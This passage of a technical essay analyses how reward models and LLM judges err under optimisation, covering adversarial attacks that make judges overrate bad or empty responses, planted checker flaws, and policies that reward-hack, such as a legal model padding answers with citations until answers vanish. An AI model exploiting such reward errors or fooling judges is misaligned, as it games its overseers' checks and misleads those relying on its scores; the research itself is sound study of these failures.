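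*Adversarial Training of Reward Models* uses reinforcement learning to train an attacking policy to produce responses that a target reward model scores above the starting policy's average but a second reward model scores very low. In a synthetic test, an attack counted as a success only if its gold reward was also almost two standard deviations below average. With four attempts per prompt, the attacker succeeded on every test prompt. A policy trained in the ordinary way, for three times the number of steps that gave the best results, succeeded on 1.3% of them, and its responses mostly remained good, with quirks such as excessive formatting.

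The researchers then attacked three leading reward models and asked people to compare each adversarial response with an ordinary one, with about 50 comparisons per model. People judged the adversarial response worse in 100% of cases for a model with 27 billion parameters, 83% for one with 70 billion and 79% for one with 340 billion.

The attacker's success on new prompts is evidence against isotropy on the prompt test, because an attacker could not learn errors that were independent from prompt to prompt. The naming test also counts against isotropy, because the attacks have simple descriptions. One model gave high scores to responses that repeated the prompt, another to long responses with gibberish in the middle, and the third to responses without punctuation. But people described these flaws only after the search had found them.

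The attacks transferred weakly or not at all, but the search favours this result. The attacker loses reward when the second model also overrates a response, so it avoids errors that the two models share. The weak transfer is therefore limited evidence that the models' errors are independent.

The same work shows that ordinary samples can reveal little about such errors. Disagreement between two reward models had a correlation of only −0.05 with the gold reward among the starting policy's responses, compared with −0.70 among the attacker's.

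For the naming test, it is better to choose the features before looking at the errors. In *reWordBench*, Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025) designed 28 changes to prompts and responses without reference to any particular reward model. The changes include typing errors, paraphrases, added quotation marks and different layouts for mathematical answers, and none should alter which of two responses is better. The researchers applied them to a standard benchmark and measured how often ten leading reward models still chose the better response.

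All ten models became less accurate, and many of the measured accuracies fell below 50%. Random errors could explain a drop in accuracy, because changing the text moves it to another part of the field, where the errors are different. But they would not explain accuracies below 50%, because errors without a consistent direction would weaken a preference without reversing it.

In the original benchmark's mathematics questions, every correct solution presented its final answer in one format and every incorrect solution used another. When Wu and colleagues swapped the formats, one model's accuracy fell from above 95% to 73%. Across many questions, the model had partly relied on answer format, a feature that people can name. Every model had weaknesses of this kind, but to different degrees. The most accurate scoring model on the original benchmark lost first place after 18 of the 28 changes.

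Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, measured five strong reward models and found that several known biases persist despite earlier attempts to correct them. They also found biases towards the styles of particular language models and towards answers in a certain position. These results are evidence on both the transfer test and the naming test. Some of the failures are hard to correct with a linear change inside the model, so a feature that people can name may not correspond to a single direction in the model's representation.

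### Does adversarial training remove the errors?

Zhao and colleagues trained a new 7-billion-parameter judge on 160,000 ordinary examples and 20,000 responses cut off after their first sentence, which they labelled incorrect. None of the ten test responses appeared in the training data. The judge accepted only 0.1% of the test responses and still agreed closely with people.

Most of this improvement came from the ordinary examples. The original 7-billion-parameter model accepted 12.6% of the empty responses, and an existing judge trained only on the 160,000 ordinary examples accepted 1.1%. The extra responses helped more in the worst case, where the acceptance rate fell from 11.5% to 2.9%.

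Li and colleagues tried their own texts on the new judge, and at least one text succeeded on 2% to 10% of the questions. None succeeded when appended to incorrect solutions. The training had therefore worked on more than the examples it used, but a stronger search still found errors.

A second experiment by Li and colleagues shows that a judge can learn to reject known attacks without becoming safer against others. After they trained a specialised judge, Omni-Judge, to reject texts from their collection, the success rate of those texts fell from 99% to zero. But a separate set of texts, found using models from other families, succeeded on about 30% of the questions before training and about 32% afterwards. When they balanced the training examples across nine kinds of attack, the success rate of the separate set fell to 10%, and the rate for nearly 4,000 texts they discovered later was 12%.

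The results show little sign that training moved the errors elsewhere. The errors outside the training examples existed before training, and narrow training did not correct them. The improvement from varied examples suggests that the errors fall into groups that share a cause. In an isotropic field with a short correlation length, correcting a few hundred points would barely change the error at distant points, however varied the corrected points were.

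*Adversarial Training of Reward Models* reports a more complete defence against its own attack. In each round, the researchers added about 1,000 successful attacks to the preference data as rejected responses and trained a new reward model. After two rounds, the attack no longer worked. Policies trained against the new models improved for two to three times as many steps as before. Using many more attack examples made the results worse, perhaps because the examples were too similar.

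Errors may remain even if this attack fails. It relies on two reward models disagreeing, and the researchers acknowledge that it can miss responses that all the models overrate.

Wu and colleagues instead trained on paraphrases alone, adding a penalty to the training objective whenever a response and its paraphrase received different scores. On difficult conversations, the average loss of accuracy caused by the 28 changes fell from 16.6 to 8.7 percentage points. The model also became less sensitive to changes that are not paraphrases, so the errors again seem to have common causes.

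But half of the loss remained, and accuracy on the original difficult conversations fell from 70.6% to 66.4%. Even after the changes, the new model was less accurate than the standard one on safety questions. In policy optimisation, a language-model judge preferred the results of the new reward model in up to 59% of comparisons.

### Why training a policy selects shared errors

A search on a single prompt can exploit any error it finds there. A trained policy uses the same weights for every prompt, so it improves most easily through changes that raise scores on many prompts at once.

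The field on the sphere can show how large this effect is. Suppose a policy makes the same change x to its responses to all M prompts, and prompt i gives an error of gᵢ · x. Let the entries of any two prompts' vectors have a correlation ρ, which is the share of the error's variance common to all prompts. As with averaged reward models, the variance of each entry shrinks to ρ + (1 − ρ)/M, so the largest average error in N dimensions is about

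√(N(ρ + (1 − ρ)/M)).

The table gives this maximum for N = 1,000, in standard deviations of the error on one prompt.

| Prompts M | No shared error | 1% of variance shared | 10% of variance shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31.6 | 31.6 | 31.6 |
| 100 | 3.2 | 4.5 | 10.4 |
| 10,000 | 0.3 | 3.2 | 10.0 |

On a single prompt, error shared across prompts makes no difference to how much a search can gain. Across 10,000 prompts, it accounts for nearly all of the gain, even if it makes up only 1% of the variance. The gain from shared error also carries over to new prompts, while the gain from errors particular to the training prompts does not.

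A real policy can respond differently to each prompt, so if a prompt recurs in training, the policy could also memorise a response that the reward model happens to overrate. But training samples few responses to each prompt. The largest of 32 independent normal errors is on average only about 2.1 standard deviations above the mean, and memorising the response with that error would not help with other prompts.

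Noise that changes each time the reward model scores a response gives the policy even less to learn. In *Exploration vs Exploitation*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) analyse a common training method that compares each response's reward with the average for a group of responses to the same prompt. If a coin flip decides each reward, a response's expected advantage over that average is zero. They prove that a common limit on the size of updates introduces only a small bias, which is not a useful learning signal. Training on random rewards can still change a policy, and accuracy improved under it in several model families.

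*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) tests shared errors by planting them in an otherwise correct checker. One planted rule accepted any response with a certain feature. When the rule always applied, the policy learned to produce the feature and training collapsed. When it applied 80% of the time, training was much slower but did not collapse completely. One run began to exploit the rule but started to recover after about 100 steps. At 50%, the policy did not exploit the rule, and training was almost as good as with a correct checker.

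A likely reason is that the planted feature competes with correct answers as a source of reward. If the rule applies half the time, using the feature gives an average reward of 0.5. A policy that can answer more than half of the questions correctly gets more reward by answering them. A shared error is therefore dangerous only if exploiting it gives more reward than the policy can get from correct answers.

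*Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of such experiments, finds the same broad pattern. Wrong answers that a checker accepts lead to plateaus or collapse if the policy can produce them at will, while random errors mostly delay learning. Systematic errors that the policy cannot trigger have a limited effect or reduce accuracy gradually. The review also reports that random errors can lower final accuracy when the training budget is fixed and there is a KL penalty.

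The policy also has to come across an error before training can reinforce it. Li and colleagues trained ten policies on MATH problems against the same vulnerable judge, and five collapsed after learning to exploit it. On GSM8K, three of ten collapsed. With a judge trained to reject the attacks, none of the 20 runs collapsed. Training may miss an isolated error that the starting policy almost never encounters. It can reach rare outputs more easily if the reward rises gradually, as it does when each extra sentence adds a little to the reward.

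In *Better Call Reward*, Sahoo and Shenk (2026) used a reward of this gradual kind to train a language model with 8 billion parameters on yes-or-no legal questions. The reward formula scored citations, legal terms and length, and did not depend on the question or on whether the answer was correct. Because they wrote the formula by hand, the experiment shows how training exploits a shared error, but not how often learned reward models contain one.

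The policy produced 32 responses to each of 476 questions during training. The researchers then tested it on 320 new questions.

| Measure | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Citations per response | 0.06 | 0.61 |
| Legal terms per response | 0.09 | 1.08 |
| Words per response | 107 | 193 |
| Responses with a readable answer | 90.0% | 10.9% |
| Correct answers, as a share of all questions | 50.0% | 7.2% |

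Accuracy fell by 0.43, and it fell in all 16 kinds of legal task. The same features earned reward on every question, so what the policy learned carried over to questions it was not trained on.

The drop mostly reflects missing answers, so it is weak evidence about the policy's legal reasoning. Responses were supposed to end with the answer and could not exceed 256 tokens. The formula rewarded length beyond that limit, so the responses filled the available space, and the limit may have cut off the answer. Of the roughly 35 responses that contained an answer, 66% were correct, compared with 56% before training. On a smaller set of questions, only five responses contained an answer, and one was correct. The experiment was a single training run.

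Optimisation can exploit an error that a learned judge repeats across inputs, without changing any weights. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) describes a defect-identification system whose developers revised its instructions to improve a judge's ratings. After one revision adopted the judge's preferred vocabulary, the share of explanations the judge approved rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the system's precision in identifying defects did not change. The same instructions applied to every input, so the revision could succeed only by exploiting an error that the judge made repeatedly.

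## Which changes would make the random-field model more realistic?

The smallest useful change is to make the error grow steadily in one direction and leave random noise in all the others. This model still has an exact solution, and its gold reward rises and then falls.

### One feature that helps, then harms

Take a single feature z, such as length, on a scale that makes it standard normal under the starting policy. The proxy reward rises in proportion to z, while the gold reward rises at first and then falls:

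U = az, V = az − bz²/2.

The error is bz²/2. Gao and colleagues suggest length as an example of such a feature, and they mention that in other experiments policies wrote very long answers when people would have preferred short ones.

Exponential tilting moves the mean of z from 0 to some value t and leaves its variance at 1, at a cost of K = t²/2 nats. The average of z² rises by t², so the gold reward changes by at − bt²/2. Since t = √2·d, where d is the square root of K,

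gain in gold reward = √2·a·d − b·d².

This is the formula d(α − βd) that Gao and colleagues fitted to best-of-n, with α = √2·a and β = b. For a = 1 and b = 0.25, the gain peaks at 2 when t = 4 (8 nats) and falls to zero at 32 nats. Best-of-n gives nearly the same curve in this model, with a peak of 2.1 at about 9 nats, or 20,000 samples.

The proxy in this example, az, is the best linear prediction of the gold reward under the starting policy, apart from a constant, because z and z² are uncorrelated there. More data from that policy would not improve it. It explains 97% of the variation in gold reward, a correlation of 0.985. If the remaining 3% were random noise, the gain at 8 nats would be 4 instead of 2. Once the policy has moved to t, the best linear prediction has slope a − bt, so a reward model retrained at the peak would give the feature zero weight.

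The gold reward declines only if the feature eventually lowers quality. If extra length didn't affect quality, the gold reward would stay level however long the answers became. Gao and colleagues similarly note that selecting for a feature that merely shares a cause with quality acts much like selecting for noise.

### What the fit cannot identify

Other errors produce exactly the same parabola. One example has many standard normal features instead of one, and an error of b|z|²/2, where |z| is the distance from the centre. Tilting still moves the mean by t in one direction and raises the average of |z|² by t², so the gain is unchanged. Here the reward model overrates whatever is unusual, equally in every direction. This error is isotropic in Benning's wider sense, though not stationary. A good fit to the formula therefore doesn't show whether the error has a preferred direction.

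An experiment could distinguish the two cases by moving a policy 4 units in a direction unrelated to the proxy, which is a KL divergence of 8 nats in both cases. The gold reward falls by 2 if the error depends on distance, and doesn't change if the error depends only on the one feature.

The match also holds only for best-of-n. Reinforcement learning approximates tilting, but its measured curves followed a different formula, d(α − β log d). Gao and colleagues point out that a policy can change in ways that increase the KL divergence without affecting either reward. In the one-feature model, such changes would stretch the curve horizontally by an amount the model doesn't predict.

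The quadratic loss also cannot continue forever if the error is bounded. Wahi notes that when all errors lie within a range of width M, the gap between average proxy and gold reward can change by at most M√(K/2). The gap also cannot change by more than M, which is the tighter limit above 2 nats. In the example the gap grows by K/4, so if the error had a range of 2 points, the gold reward would have to depart from the parabola no later than 8 nats, where it peaks. The whole gain can disappear at 32 nats only if the average error grows by 8 points, as much as the proxy reward has grown.

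### Adding random noise

Now add a random-field error e with standard deviation σ to the proxy, so that U = az + e, and keep the gold reward as before. If the responses lie many correlation lengths apart, e is an independent normal draw for each one. Tilting then shifts z and e in proportion to their contributions to the score, and

gain in gold reward = √2·a²·d / √(a² + σ²) − b·a²·d² / (a² + σ²).

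The table uses a = σ = 1 and b = 0.25. In each row, the gain in proxy reward is the sum of the other three values.

| K in nats | Gain in proxy reward | Part due to noise | Part due to the feature's error | Gain in gold reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| 4 | 4 | 2 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| 16 | 8 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| 36 | 12 | 6 | 4.5 | 1.5 |
| 64 | 16 | 8 | 8 | 0 |

The noise accounts for half of every gain in proxy reward. The feature's error is negligible at first but grows in proportion to K, while the noise grows only in proportion to √K. The random-field model is therefore a good approximation under weak optimisation, but under strong optimisation the feature determines the result, even though it contributes only 3% of the error's variance among ordinary responses.

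Noise doubles the KL divergence needed to reach the highest possible gain, from 8 to 16 nats, but that gain is still 2. Averaging many reward models that share the feature's error but have independent noise would make the gain peak, and start to decline, at 8 nats again. The peak gain rises only if b gets smaller relative to a².

Gao and colleagues interpret the two constants in their formula similarly, attributing the shortfall in α to noise and most of β to failures outside the training distribution. But in the mixed model, noise also affects β, which equals b·a²/(a² + σ²). Larger reward models presumably have less noise, which alone would raise β. The measured β fell as reward models grew, so if the mixed model is right, b fell even faster.

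They also calculate the effect of retraining. If a policy covers a total distance d in k equal rounds, with a new reward model for each, and the reinforcement-learning formula restarts every round, the final gold reward is β·d·log k higher than after a single round of the same total distance. The loss they attribute to noise remains. They acknowledge that the formula can't hold for very large k. In the mixed model, retraining can at best keep the policy at the peak.

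The noise term also contains no information about direction. Any normally distributed part of the score that has no effect on quality enters the formula only through its variance. Average reward curves, such as the best-of-n curve, are therefore the same whether σ² is spread over 4,096 directions or comes from a harmless preference for bold text. Ensembles, transferred attacks and tests of named features can distinguish these cases.

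### A judge that aims at the wrong answer

In the one-feature model the error is curved and the proxy is straight. Halder and Pehlevan (2026), in *Demystifying LLM-as-a-Judge*, study nearly the reverse. A system gives numerical answers y that are normally distributed around its own best guess. The correct answer is μ_T, but the judge believes it is μ_R, and scores each answer by minus its squared distance from μ_R. The gold reward is minus the squared distance from μ_T, so the error is

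U − V = 2(μ_R − μ_T)·y + a constant,

a straight line in y.

Suppose the answers are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the correct answer is 1, and the judge gives higher scores to answers closer to 3. With one sample, the average squared error is 2. Choosing the highest-scoring of five samples reduces it to 0.47, because the chosen answer moves towards 3 as samples are added and tends to be near 1 when there are five. With 100 samples the error is about 2.4, and it approaches 4 as the number grows. If the judge instead favoured answers closer to 1.2, the error would keep falling with more samples and approach 0.04.

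Halder and Pehlevan derive the distribution of answers from Bayesian linear regression with many inputs, and choose among k samples with probabilities proportional to exp(U/T), where T is a temperature. They find the same two regimes. When the judge is close to the truth, results keep improving as k grows, but when it is far from the truth, they are best at some finite k. For a fixed k, the best T can also be above zero. If the judge is exactly right and T is zero, the squared error falls as 1/k².

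When T is above zero, the best judge's target lies slightly beyond the correct answer, on the side away from the system's own guess, to make up for the weak selection. An independent random error can't help in this way on average.

Halder and Pehlevan checked the predictions on school mathematics problems, with Llama-3-8B-Instruct writing the answers. With a general-purpose language model as judge, there was a best number of samples and a best temperature. With a specialised model that checks each step of the reasoning, errors fell almost steadily as the number of samples grew. They call these checks qualitative, and the results don't show that the judge's mistakes are linear.

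### What a correlation can guarantee

Both models specify the error exactly. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) assumes only that proxy and gold reward have a positive correlation r under a starting policy, and proves a lower bound on the improvement in gold reward. The bound uses the chi-squared divergence mentioned earlier as a remedy for heavy tails.

For a single prompt, such a bound takes only a few lines. Divide each reward by its standard deviation under the starting policy, and write the proxy as r times the gold reward plus a remainder. The remainder has variance 1 − r². By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, a new policy at chi-squared divergence χ² can raise the remainder's average by at most √((1 − r²)χ²). Therefore

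gain in V / σ_V ≥ (1/r) · [gain in U / σ_U − √((1 − r²)χ²)].

In the one-feature example without noise, r is 0.985 and χ² is exp(t²) − 1. The guaranteed gain reaches its maximum of 1.0 at about 1.2 nats and falls to zero at 2.6 nats, whereas the actual gold reward keeps rising until 8 nats. The bound is conservative because it covers every error with that correlation, including adversarially designed ones.

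In tasks with many steps, Laidlaw and colleagues compare two policies by their occupancy measures, meaning how often each policy visits each state and takes each action there. The usual penalty compares only the actions, and a small change in actions can lead to very different states. They tested this comparison in traffic control, pandemic policy, blood glucose regulation and language-model training. In the traffic task, the proxy was average speed and the true objective was a short total commute.

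In all four, the proxy correlated with the true reward under the starting policy, but unrestricted optimisation lowered the true reward below its starting level. Penalising changes in the occupancy measure gave higher true rewards than penalising changes in actions. The chi-squared version was often better than the KL version and less sensitive to the strength of the penalty. These results support penalties that react strongly to rare behaviour, but they don't show what shape the error has, since many shapes would break the correlation.

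### From possible to likely catastrophe

In *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) ask how accurate a proxy must be to exclude the worst outcome. In one example, an agent controls two railway switches. People value the four possible settings at 0.9, 0.7, 0.4 and 0, and the last causes a crash. If a proxy agrees on the first three but values the crash at 1, it is wrong about only one setting, yet full optimisation chooses the crash. They prove that if people regard no outcome as perfect, a proxy that misjudges a single outcome can still lead to the worst one, however many outcomes there are. With continuous outcomes, a proxy can match human values almost everywhere and still have a thin spike at the worst point.

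These are proofs that such proxies exist. Cross and colleagues say that the spike is not a natural error and that they have no probability distribution over proxies. A random-error model adds such a distribution, which changes the conclusion. Suppose the proxy correctly scores all but one of a million equally likely outcomes, and the exception is chosen at random and given the highest score. Full optimisation then selects the misscored outcome, which has average value in expectation and is the worst outcome only one time in a million. Selecting it with certainty requires 13.8 nats of KL divergence, and best-of-1,000 would encounter it about once in 1,000 attempts.

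An average outcome can still be a disaster if the starting policy does much better than average. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* bases its argument on this difference. Its main theorem assumes that the true rewards of different outcomes are independent draws, so they have even less structure than a random field with a correlation length. Most outcomes are worth almost nothing. An agent that acts at random still preserves some value because it changes little, as when a robot with an untrained controller falls over and lies still. A very capable agent with an uninformative objective changes the world much more and ends up with an outcome worth almost nothing.

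The theorem gives a minimum for the information that a safe proxy must contain about the true reward:

information ≥ D / p.

Here p is the highest probability with which a capable agent could bring about any one outcome, averaged over possible environments. D is the KL divergence between two biased coins. One lands heads with probability equal to the lowest acceptable reward, and the other with probability slightly above the reward from optimising an uninformative objective. If these probabilities are 0.5 and 0.001, D is about 4 bits. If p is one in a million, the proxy then needs at least 4 million bits. The largest dataset used by Aouad and colleagues has 300,000 comparisons, which contain at most 300,000 bits, although pretraining may add many more.

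So much information is required because most outcomes are out of reach in any given environment, so the proxy has to rank many alternatives correctly. Generalisation should reduce this requirement. A second theorem allows the reward to be constant within groups of similar outcomes, which is a crude form of correlation length. In that theorem, p refers to whole groups. The paper argues that grouping may not reduce the requirement much, because similar outcomes tend to be reachable or unreachable together.

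Limited optimisation can still help. The paper proves that, under a mild condition and for any positive amount of information, optimising some proxy at some strength beats the best uninformed policy. Like the climb from an already good response, this produces a rise and then a fall even though the error has no preferred direction.

### Structure in the environment

The rise and fall can also come from limits on what is possible, even if the proxy's error is very simple. John Wentworth proposed this in the discussion of Garrabrant's question and suggested modelling the causes of a good outcome as a graph instead of adding noise to a function.

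His example is the story of Soviet nail factories judged by the number of nails they made. The nails' value depends on their number, size and strength. Adding machines affects only the number, so the proxy, nail count, is a good guide to how many machines to buy. Changing the mould affects both number and size, so a factory can raise its count by making tiny, useless nails.

Wentworth explains in *Constructing Goodhart* that a graph with random settings would not show this conflict between number and size at first. A random mould is as likely to be too large as too small, and shrinking one that is too large improves both number and size. The conflict appears at the Pareto frontier, where no quantity can improve without another getting worse. Wentworth expects real systems to start near that frontier, because people readily agree to improvements that have no drawback.

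David Manheim, who with Garrabrant wrote the classification of Goodhart effects that Gao and colleagues use, agreed that random functions were a poor starting point. But he had tried simulating random causal graphs and selecting the quantities that correlated best with the goal, and found neither very useful. He argued that people don't choose measures at random, but understand some of the causal structure and make particular mistakes about the rest. His objection applies to any model that draws errors from a convenient distribution, including the one-feature model if nobody can say which feature matters.

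A comment on Wentworth's post led to a much simpler example. Let the possible outcomes be the points of the disc x² + y² ≤ 1, the gold reward x + y and the proxy x. A path starts at x = 0, y = 0.6 and moves right. The gold reward rises from 0.6 to 1.4, where the path meets the edge at x = 0.8. The proxy can increase further only if the path follows the edge down to x = 1, y = 0, where the gold reward has fallen to 1. The error (proxy minus gold) is −y, a linear function that stays constant until the path reaches the edge.

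Cross and colleagues consider proxies that increase with everything people value but trade the parts off at the wrong rates. They prove that such a proxy can guarantee a bad result exactly when some point on the Pareto frontier is bad. For example, a restaurant agent rewarded for both meals served and customer satisfaction could sacrifice satisfaction completely if its proxy traded the two off at the wrong rate.

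### Random rewards on a bounded set of policies

Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, found the same geometry in small simulated environments. They represent a policy by its occupancy measure, a list of numbers. For every reward function, the total reward is a linear function (a weighted sum) of these numbers. The possible lists form a polytope, a many-dimensional solid with flat faces. Optimising the proxy reward moves the policy in a straight line through the interior until it meets a face, then along that face. If the angle between the true and proxy rewards is below 90 degrees, the true reward rises on the first stretch, but it can start to fall each time the path changes direction.

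For each environment, they drew two reward functions at random, used one as the true reward, and mixed the two in different proportions to make ten proxies. The environments included grids, trees and random networks of up to 512 states. In 19.3% of the experiments, the true reward rose and then fell.

This figure doesn't contradict the random-field model, because the model allows declines in individual runs. If the entries of both reward functions were normal with mean zero, the two functions would have proportional covariances. The result for equal correlation lengths would then apply whatever the shape of the polytope, and the true reward averaged over all draws would rise with the proxy. Karwowski and colleagues used uniform distributions with nonzero means, so this holds only roughly for their experiments. The share of declining runs matters more if a reward model makes the same error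 on every prompt, because averaging over prompts then can't cancel the error and the developer gets the result of a single draw.

They also derive a stopping rule. If the angle between the true and proxy rewards is at most θ, the rule stops optimization when the proxy gains less per unit of distance than sin θ times its steepest possible gain. On the disc, θ is 45 degrees. A path that starts at x = 0, y = 0.9 meets the edge, follows it and stops at x = y = 0.71, where the gold reward is highest. In the simulations, the rule prevented every decline in the true reward. But because it allows for every true reward within the angle, it is cautious, and it lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment.

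The effect of a reward error also depends on how the policy generalises, so a model of the error alone would not predict it. In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026), a proxy equals the true reward except that it scores one mediocre output as low as the bad ones. This error can help training, presumably by keeping the policy from settling on that output. But if the mediocre output's features are very similar to the best output's, the same error prevents the policy from ever giving the best output a high probability.

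For language models, a limit on response length can act like the edge of the disc. This may have happened in Sahoo and Shenk's legal experiment, where most responses lost their final answer. Repeating the experiment with a higher limit, and with a reward for length that stops increasing well below that limit, would test this explanation. If the answers were missing because responses ran out of space, they should return.
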